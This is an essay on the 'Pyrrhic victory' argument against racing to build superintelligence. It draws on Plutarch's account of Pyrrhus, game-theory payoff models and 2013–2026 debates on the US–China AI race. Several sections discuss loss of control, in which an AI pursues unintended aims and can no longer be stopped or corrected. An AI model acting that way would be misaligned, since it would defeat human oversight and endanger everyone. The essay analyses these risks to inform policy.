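# Pyrrhic victory as an argument against racing to build unsafe AI

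## Pyrrhus's victories over Rome and what the phrase came to mean

Critics of the race to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field) argue that a laboratory or country that gets there first with an unsafe system will have won a Pyrrhic victory, one that harms the winner so much that it amounts to a defeat. They fear loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop or correct it anymore.

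The phrase "Pyrrhic victory" comes from Pyrrhus, king of Epirus in north-western Greece, who crossed to Italy to help the Greek city of Tarentum in a war against Rome. He beat the Romans at Heraclea in 280 BC and at Asculum in 279 BC, but by the end of 275 BC he had lost the war. The fullest surviving account is Plutarch's *Life of Pyrrhus*, written around AD 100, nearly four centuries after the events. Plutarch cared more about the king's character than the campaign, and he took his casualty figures from earlier historians, who disagreed.

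### Heraclea and Asculum

The fighting at Heraclea swung back and forth until Pyrrhus's elephants frightened the Roman horses and his Thessalian cavalry charged. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian who worked in Rome in the first century BC, put the dead at nearly 15,000 Romans and 13,000 of Pyrrhus's men. Hieronymus of Cardia, who lived through the period, gave 7,000 and fewer than 4,000. Plutarch reports both figures without choosing between them. He adds that Pyrrhus's dead were his best troops and included the friends and generals he trusted most.

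The victory let Pyrrhus take the Roman camp, win over some of Rome's allied cities and march to within about 37 miles of Rome. He then offered peace, promising to return his prisoners without ransom and help Rome subdue Italy, and asked only for friendship and the safety of Tarentum. Most senators leaned towards accepting until Appius Claudius, old and blind, had himself carried into the senate and talked them out of it. Rome answered that it would discuss peace once Pyrrhus had left Italy. In the Dryden–Clough translation of Plutarch's *Lives*, Pyrrhus's envoy Cineas reported that the consul had already raised an army twice as large as the beaten one, and that Rome had many times that number of men fit to serve. Cineas feared they were fighting a hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost old ones.

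So Pyrrhus had to fight again. On the first day at Asculum a fast river with wooded banks kept his cavalry and elephants out of the battle. Early on the second day he sent troops to occupy the bad ground, which forced the Romans to meet him on the level, and the elephants drove them back to their camp. Hieronymus counted 6,000 Roman dead and took the figure for Pyrrhus's losses, 3,505, from the king's own commentaries. (The Dryden–Clough translation prints 3,550.)

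Dionysius told a different story, in which the armies fought a single battle until sunset and nobody clearly won. Pyrrhus took a javelin in the arm, Italian allies of Rome plundered his baggage, and more than 15,000 men died. Translators differ on whether that number is the total or the losses on each side. Dryden–Clough has 15,000 "in all", while the history of Rome on Ellopos gives 15,000 for each side, on the assumption that the figure includes the wounded. The Greek text in a University of Hamburg database ends with *hekaterōn*, "of each", which favours 15,000 per side. The history on Ellopos nevertheless treats Hieronymus's lower figures as credible.

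If Hieronymus was right, Pyrrhus lost fewer than six men for every ten Romans in both battles. A general can usually sustain losses at that rate, but Pyrrhus could not, because Rome could replace its soldiers more easily than he could.

### Why one more victory would have ruined him

Plutarch writes that when someone congratulated Pyrrhus after Asculum, he replied that one more victory over the Romans would leave his side "utterly ruined". Plutarch explains that Pyrrhus had lost much of the force he had brought with him and nearly all his friends and generals. He had nobody left to summon from home, and his Italian allies were losing interest. But the Roman army filled up again "as if from a fountain gushing forth indoors", and defeat only made the Romans angrier.

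By the low casualty figures, Pyrrhus lost about 7,500 men in the two battles. He had embarked for Italy with about 25,500, counting cavalry, archers and slingers. Some of the dead were surely Italian allies, so he lost less of his original force than those numbers suggest. Still, an army that cannot recruit replacements will not survive many such battles, however well it fights.

Other writers give different versions of the remark. In Diodorus, a Sicilian Greek historian of the first century BC, Pyrrhus answers a friend that after one more win he will have none of the soldiers who crossed with him left. Orosius, a Christian author of the early fifth century AD, has a similar line in Book 4 of his history, where Pyrrhus says that after another such victory "I shall return to Epirus without one soldier." In his account, Pyrrhus had put up an inscription in the temple of Jupiter at Tarentum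 declaring that he had defeated the Romans and that they had defeated him, and he made the remark when his allies rebuked him for it.

The versions disagree on the date. Orosius places the exchange after Heraclea, and Diodorus's modern editor ties Diodorus's version to the same battle. Plutarch's *Life* places it after Asculum, but in a collection of sayings, the *Regum et imperatorum apophthegmata*, Plutarch says only that Pyrrhus had by then won twice. In Orosius's account, Asculum could not have prompted the exchange, because he counts that battle as a Roman victory, with 5,000 Romans dead against 20,000 on Pyrrhus's side. No one can check whether Pyrrhus ever said anything of the kind. The versions share the idea that he was losing an army he could not rebuild.

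They also refer to Pyrrhus's next victory. The two he had already won had not finished him. Within a year or so, he had gone to Sicily at the invitation of Greek cities there and was overrunning Carthage's territory on the island with 30,000 infantry, 2,500 cavalry and 200 ships. The Carthaginians offered him money and ships for peace. He refused, demanded that they leave Sicily and began forcing the Greek cities to supply oarsmen for an invasion of Africa. When he put to death one of the two leading Syracusans who had invited him, the cities turned on him.

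Pyrrhus returned to Italy in 276 BC, lost many ships to the Carthaginians on the way and reached Tarentum with 20,000 infantry and 3,000 cavalry. Few of his old Samnite allies joined him, because they resented his absence. In 275 BC he tried to surprise a Roman army near Beneventum by marching at night through dense woods. His lights went out, his men got lost, and the Romans saw them at daybreak. The Romans routed his leading troops and later used javelins to drive his elephants back through his own ranks. He went home with 8,000 infantry, 500 cavalry and no money.

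In the *Life of Pyrrhus*, Plutarch attributes the failure to temperament. He thought Pyrrhus always wanted what he did not have, and so never secured what he did. Antigonus, a rival king, compared him to a dice player who throws well but does not know how to use the throw. The proverb simplifies this history. Two victories with heavy losses weakened Pyrrhus, but it took a quarrel with his allies and an outright defeat to drive him out of Italy.

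### Cadmean victories

The Greeks already called a victory that ruined the victor a Cadmean victory. Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BC, used the term in his *Histories* for a sea battle off Corsica. The Phocaeans, Greek settlers on the island, had been raiding their neighbours, and the Etruscans and Carthaginians each sent sixty ships against them. The Phocaeans won with sixty ships of their own, but they lost forty, and the other twenty were unfit for battle because their rams were twisted. They loaded their families and whatever else would fit, and left Corsica for good.

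Herodotus's translator, A. D. Godley, traces the phrase "Cadmean victory" to Eteocles and Polynices, descendants of Cadmus who fought for Thebes and killed each other. On that reading, victor and vanquished suffer alike. Diodorus called all of Pyrrhus's victories Cadmean, but he meant that the victors suffer misfortune while the defeated are in no danger, because their dominion is so large. Rome did recover from both battles and went on to take Italy. Critics of the AI race fear something closer to Godley's reading, a disaster that would harm the loser as much as the winner.

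### Worse than not fighting, or worse than losing?

Calling a victory "equivalent to a defeat" can mean that winning was worse than never having fought, or that it was worse than losing would have been. People who use the phrase seldom say which they mean, and Pyrrhus's war supports one claim much more strongly than the other.

In Plutarch's account, Cineas argued against the expedition before it sailed by asking Pyrrhus what he would do after beating Rome. Pyrrhus said he would take Italy, then Sicily, then Carthage, then Macedonia and Greece. After that, he said, they would live at ease, drink all day and enjoy good conversation. Cineas asked what prevented them from doing so now, since they already had everything they needed for it, without the bloodshed. The question troubled Pyrrhus but did not change his mind. He came home with only 8,500 men, which makes it hard to say that Cineas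 was wrong.

The claim that winning was worse for Pyrrhus than losing is poorly supported. He gained new allies after his victory at Heraclea and marched almost to Rome, whereas his defeat at Beneventum lost him Italy. If he had lost at Heraclea too, he would have suffered the casualties without any of the gains.

Payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is for one player, make the distinction clearer. Suppose peace is worth 0, victory −3 and defeat −5. Winning is then better than losing but worse than not fighting.

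Now suppose that two states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to fight or hold back. If both hold back, they have peace. If only one fights, it wins. If both fight, each has an even chance of victory, which gives an expected payoff of −4, halfway between −3 and −5. (The example sets the same price on victory whether or not the enemy resists, which is a simplification.) One state's payoffs look like this, and the other's are the mirror image:

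| | Rival holds back | Rival fights |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −5 |
| Fight | −3 | −4 |

A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. Here, a state's best response is to hold back if its rival holds back (0 rather than −3) and to fight if its rival fights (−4 rather than −5). In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both fight.

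Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Both states prefer peace, and each will keep it as long as it trusts the other to do the same. With these payoffs, modest trust is enough, because fighting becomes the better choice only when a state thinks the chance that its rival will fight is above three in four. Beyond that point, it goes to war to avoid defeat, even though it would prefer peace to victory.

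Changing the value of victory from −3 to +2, so that winning beats peace, turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Fighting then yields more than holding back, whether the rival holds back (2 against 0) or fights (−1.5 against −5). The only equilibrium is war, at −1.5 each, although both players would prefer peace at 0. Persuading them that victory is really worth −3 therefore turns a game in which war is certain into one in which peace can hold.

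The prospect of a Pyrrhic victory makes peace certain only if winning is worse than losing. If victory is worth −6 and defeat −5, holding back is the best response even to a rival who fights, whatever the odds of winning. Fighting back replaces a certain defeat with some chance of victory, which helps only if victory is better than defeat.

The same reasoning applies to an AI race, a competition between laboratories or states to build the most powerful AI first, in which taking care slows a competitor down. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, counts two such races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. Losing means that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. The essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces that term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

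The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes Washington and Beijing as stuck in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. In the example's terms, each government values victory at −3 and defeat at −5. A government in that position can accept that its victory would be Pyrrhic, meaning worse than not racing, and still race because it expects its rival to.

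## How the idea entered arguments about AI, 2013 to 2024

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. It began as a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Researchers still cite it, for instance in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

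Each team in the model has a capability, which depends on chance, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took. A team that wins with safety 0.6 therefore has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

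In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how bad it considers a rival's success relative to a disaster. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with enmity 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

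If enmity is 0.3, a rival's safe win is worth 0.7. Winning with safety *s* is worth *s* on average, so a team that wins with safety below 0.7 does worse than if it had let a fully careful rival win. In general, winning is worse than losing to a fully careful rival when the winner's chance of causing a disaster is greater than its enmity.

Rivals may not be fully careful, though. To find out how careful they would be, Armstrong and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, starting with the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Call the number of teams *n*, enmity *e* and the highest possible capability *µ*. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are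 1/*n* of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

With five teams, enmity 0.3 and *µ* = 1, the safety level is two thirds. The winner's expected payoff is 0.67, slightly less than the 0.7 it would have got by losing to a fully careful rival, but more than the 0.47 it would have got by losing to one of its actual rivals. A team that switched to total safety on its own would win less than 3% of the time, and its expected payoff before the race would fall from 0.51 to 0.48. So each team keeps cutting corners, even though it could expect 0.76, more than the winner's 0.67, if all five were fully careful.

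The formulas also show how the danger changes with the number of teams, their enmity and what they know. With *µ* = 1, a team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability, and the probability of disaster is as follows:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
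| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

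Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capability increases the risk of disaster. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a team that leads by 0.1 therefore chooses safety 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing disaster. Teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, cannot cut safety in response to a close rival.

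The model shows that well-informed, rational competitors can race towards a disaster that all of them want to avoid. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of *µ* and the model assumes that teams understand exactly how much risk each shortcut adds.

### A Pyrrhic victory for the Communist Party

Most people who made this kind of argument over the next decade did not use the word "Pyrrhic". An exception was Craig Addison, a news editor, in his South China Morning Post column *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*. He wrote it in late 2017 or early 2018, after China's State Council announced a plan to overtake the United States in AI by 2030.

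Addison thought China had a good chance of winning a long race to superintelligence, but that the win would be Pyrrhic for the country and its ruling Communist Party, because a Party that does not tolerate dissent would have created something it could not control. He offered thin evidence, mentioning censors who ban supernatural stories and a Chinese web platform that withdrew a chatbot for answering that the Chinese dream was to live in America. A platform can easily withdraw a chatbot, so we can learn little from the episode about whether the Party could control a superintelligence.

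Addison also thought caution could lose China the race. A government afraid of losing control might keep its superintelligence locked up, which would limit what the system could do against the runner-up's. He concluded that Beijing had to compete anyway, because the Americans, Russians and others were in the same race. He expected China to regret winning, but did not think that was a reason to stop.

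### The dangers of talking about a race

If governments race because they expect their rivals to, talk of a race can itself do harm. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Researchers had already called for teams to cooperate on safety standards in a principle on "race avoidance", which Conn (2017) discussed in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*

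In a trust dilemma, constant talk of a race could convince a government that its rival will race, and so lead it to race even if the rival had no plans to.

Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made a similar point about countries in an article for *Foreign Affairs*. According to CNAS's summary (2019), he thought the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe AI, and that countries trying to win would endanger themselves as much as their opponents. Scharre expected the threat to come from humans rather than from a loss of control, and he dismissed the idea of a robot uprising.

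### When the AI wins

Katja Grace (2023), who surveys AI researchers, questioned in her Time essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* whether speed helps even a selfish competitor. She pointed out that one side in a traditional arms race can get ahead and win. In an AI race the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a competitor loses by rushing.

She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. Every sprinter adds to the strain on the ice, so being more careful than Bob does not help much if the ice cannot hold two people running. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves this out, because in its model only the winner's carelessness matters.

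Grace wrote that whether racing is a mistake depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how other competitors respond, and whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster. In her 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. By the rule above, a 10% risk makes winning worse than losing to a fully careful rival only if enmity is below 0.1. Someone who strongly dislikes the rival could therefore accept Grace's figures and still want to win.

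An obvious objection to the essay's title is that AI companies plainly are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answered that people can race without good reason. She imagined rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid the others would get the treasure first, though nobody knew whether the horses held treasure or enemy agents.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, took a harder line. He called the competition a "suicide race" in a 2023 essay and explained the term in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, he wrote, but in a suicide race both lose massively if either crosses the finish line.

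Tegmark was attacking the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead by scaling up AI quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips, and then to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Tegmark replied that this would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would cut corners. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any mental task at least as well as a human, to arrive before anyone knew how to control it. He wanted each country, out of self-interest, to forbid AGI until developers could show they had it under control, and meanwhile to make full use of safer, more limited "tool AI".

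The argument is strongest if loss of control is nearly certain, because winning then gains a country nothing and it has no reason to race. When a US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in November 2024, Tegmark (2024) wrote in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that a competitive race would almost inevitably produce an uncontrollable intelligence. Grace's survey does not show a consensus for that view, since more than half of her respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. If disaster is merely likely, a government may prefer to run the risk itself rather than leave it to a rival.

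Tegmark quoted the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play." A commenter on his post objected that the winning move is instead agreement. By Tegmark's definition, a country that stays out of the race on its own loses just as badly if its rival crosses the line.

### The case for a large lead

In June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing for an American lead in AI. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis.

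In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. He compared this to the advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much. He also argued that China could catch up by building more power plants and data centres and stealing American algorithms, and that a dictator with superintelligence could use robotic police and soldiers to make his rule permanent.

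Aschenbrenner took the danger of unsafe AI seriously and saw it as a further reason to be well ahead. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety at a critical moment, while a country with a two-month lead would have no margin and would almost certainly race on. If America barely stayed ahead, he wrote, it "would likely be a pyrrhic victory", because the struggle would have brought the world to the brink of destroying itself. Like Addison, he used the word while arguing for the need to compete.

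*Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him. When capabilities are public, a larger lead makes the winner safer, but so does lower enmity. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2, while at enmity 0.2 the same lead is enough for total safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty would hold, because either side could gain an overwhelming advantage by secretly breaking it. He proposed offering China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. Tegmark's objection that a sprint for the lead makes the other side sprint too is a serious problem for this plan. If China speeds up in response,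 or steals what America builds, the United States may end up in the close race that Aschenbrenner most feared.

Aschenbrenner and Tegmark also disagreed about how bad it would be to lose. Tegmark wrote that the losers of an AGI race would clearly be better off if a competitor controlled its AI than if unaligned machines took over, which implies an enmity below 1. Aschenbrenner warned that "we risk it all" if America and its allies lose. Taken literally, that makes losing as bad as disaster, an enmity of 1, so no risk of disaster, however high, can make winning worse than losing.

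### Where the comparison with Pyrrhus breaks down

Rome recovered, but an AI that escaped human control would ruin the loser of the race as well as the winner. Later formal work, such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), starts from that assumption. This difference from Pyrrhus's war weakens the case for dropping out. Pyrrhus could have kept his army by staying in Epirus, but a laboratory that leaves the race is safer only if the remaining competitors slow down or the eventual winner is more careful than it would have been.

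Pyrrhus's losses were certain, and he could count his dead after each battle. But a laboratory that wins an AI race with a 10% risk of disaster will probably get what it wanted. Its leaders may know the danger and decide that the gamble is worth taking, or they may believe that the risk is only 1%. Calling their victory Pyrrhic assumes that the gamble isn't worth taking, which is the point in dispute.

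Pyrrhus could learn from his costly victory at Heraclea before he fought the Romans again, but a laboratory that lost control of a superintelligence would not get another try. Accidents with weaker systems might provide a similar warning, but only if they came early enough and the laboratory's rivals took them seriously too.

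## The US–China debate since 2025: would the winner lose too?

By the summer of 2025, winning the AI race was official American policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote that line as an example of the view they oppose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

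Critics answer that such a victory would harm different groups in different ways. A war provoked by one side's attempt to dominate would hurt both countries, loss of control would hurt everyone, and concentrated power would hurt the winner's own citizens. If rivals soon copied the winner's advances, the winner would also gain less than it had expected.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out the first three of these costs in *The Manhattan Trap*, which appeared online in January 2025, two months after the congressional commission proposed its Manhattan Project. They grant the assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over states without one, and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. Supporters of racing can't easily escape this argument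 by rejecting the assumptions, because without them there is little reason to race.

### A war before anyone wins

Nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it removed rivals' ability to retaliate. China or Russia would therefore see an American project nearing completion as a threat to its own survival. Either country might decide that waiting was riskier than a limited attack on data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons.

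They see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, none of them promising. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing to build it. The United States might hide the project, but rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or the rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better security could stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the work, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

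*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Matthew Rendall, treats an attack as less certain. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that seem harmless. The paper also cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race could make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

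These are good reasons to think a deliberate strike is unlikely while superintelligence remains theoretical. They would matter less if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

### Loss of control, and whether a lead buys safety

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing implies a higher risk than its supporters admit, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is. A system that could defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. And one country could pull decisively ahead only if AI improved too quickly for its rivals to keep up, which would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control.

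Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, they write that it does not matter who "wins", because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its operators intend, and it would not pick up the preferences of whoever happens to be closest to it. They add that the Chernobyl reactor exploded even though scientists understood it and its operators had safety manuals to follow. If they are right, the competition is what Tegmark called a suicide race.

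Most AI researchers are less certain of disaster. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, Grace and colleagues found that 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answers were 5% or 10%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the same survey's finding that 40% of researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. Such an AI could emerge without causing disaster, since people might notice it and stop it. The survey is three years old, and Grace and colleagues did not ask how much a race would add to the risk.

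Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows why a risk of this size may not stop a government. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it will choose the 10% risk. But if it expected China to keep control of its system, and thought a Chinese win only 40% as bad as losing control, it would not build, because holding back would be equivalent to an 8% risk of losing control.

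Supporters of racing also argue that speed can help safety. The leader can use part of its lead to take precautions, as Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, on the racers' behalf, that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems and that those systems may eventually do safety research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

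They reply that a race leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. Also, much of their work is testing for dangerous behaviour, which is of little use if nobody will stop when a system fails. The argument about time assumes that a racing country would not put enough extra people and computing power into safety to make up for the lost time. It could, but competition would push it to use them for capabilities instead.

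A lead gives a government the chance to be careful, but it may not take that chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims.

Dario Amodei wants both caution and the democratic lead he called for in 2024. He still opposes a general pause, but his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such a wait would use up a two-month lead unless the rival waited too.

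The blogger Scott Alexander argues that safety measures slow AI developers too little to decide the race. If so, governments need not choose between winning and requiring companies to test their models. But the argument applies only to precautions that cause little delay. It does not cover the years of work that making superintelligence safe might require, or the universal halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

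### Power at home

Suppose the United States won without a war and kept control of its superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of it, whether in a company or the security services, would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, which would make a coup far easier. A racing project would also have to move quickly and in secret, so the public would have little say in the system's use. Katzke and Futerman think victory could destroy liberal democracy, which Americans who want to beat China usually say they want to protect.

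One answer is that a Chinese victory would still be worse. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided America stayed democratic, which they doubt it would. Even so, someone could reasonably prefer a country whose courts and elections might survive to one where the Communist Party already holds all the power.

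This loss of power gives citizens good reason to worry, but it is also a weak deterrent, because the people who decide whether to race may not suffer it. A president or chief executive who expected to control the system would expect to gain the power that everyone else lost.

### A lead that rivals can copy

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a victory would be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country with level 30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. To dominate, the winner would have to get far ahead and stay there.

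They give several reasons why this would be hard. Extra computing power may bring diminishing returns, which makes it easier to catch up than to pull ahead. Competitors can train their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the leader's model. Most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level 5 would stop the most capable states. A rival that could not copy the leader's work might sabotage it.

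On this view, the race may have no finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no GDP race, because no level of GDP counts as winning. Katzke and Futerman make the related point that, for AI short of superintelligence, a country might gain more by spreading the systems through its economy than by inventing them first.

The main objection is that AI might start to improve itself so quickly that a small lead would become a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage over anyone.

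If rivals can copy a lead, some of the other arguments against racing become weaker. Rivals have less reason to go to war over the lead, and the people who control the leading system have less power over other countries. Losing also becomes less frightening, because the loser can catch up. So critics cannot consistently claim both that victory would be worth very little and that it would be decisive enough for rivals to go to war over it. Supporters of racing have a similar difficulty, because the large prize that makes the race seem worthwhile also makes it dangerous.

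### Would China race anyway?

All these costs may fail to stop a government that expects its rival to race regardless. Both papers use payoffs to address this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the racers' view, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone, because the lead may not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman choose numbers that make racing alone look much worse than mutual restraint. One country's payoffs are as follows:

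| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

(Katzke and Futerman's own table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the last row here follows that reading.)

Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make the race a trust dilemma. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9. This is why they think two countries could keep an agreement even if inspectors might miss some violations. But the result depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to think its rival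 more likely than not to hold back.

Support for restraint is much weaker under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers. Racing alone is now as good as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely heavily on the exact figures, and add that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own.

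Neither paper shows that a country should hold back when its rival is certain to race. In Katzke and Futerman's model, a country facing such a rival should race too. They argue that winning is worse than not racing, but not that it is worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race because they consider the case unrealistic. They say that no country is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

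They saw little sign of a true race in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their models. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found no clear public evidence that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. It also noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do.

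That evidence makes it harder to claim that a race is inevitable, but it does not rule out a secret programme or a later change of policy. Chinese commentators do talk about a race. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September 2026 summit, state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

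### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop the technology and improve its governance. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

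The two presidents met again in Washington in September. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not limit it to systems far beyond human ability. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count.

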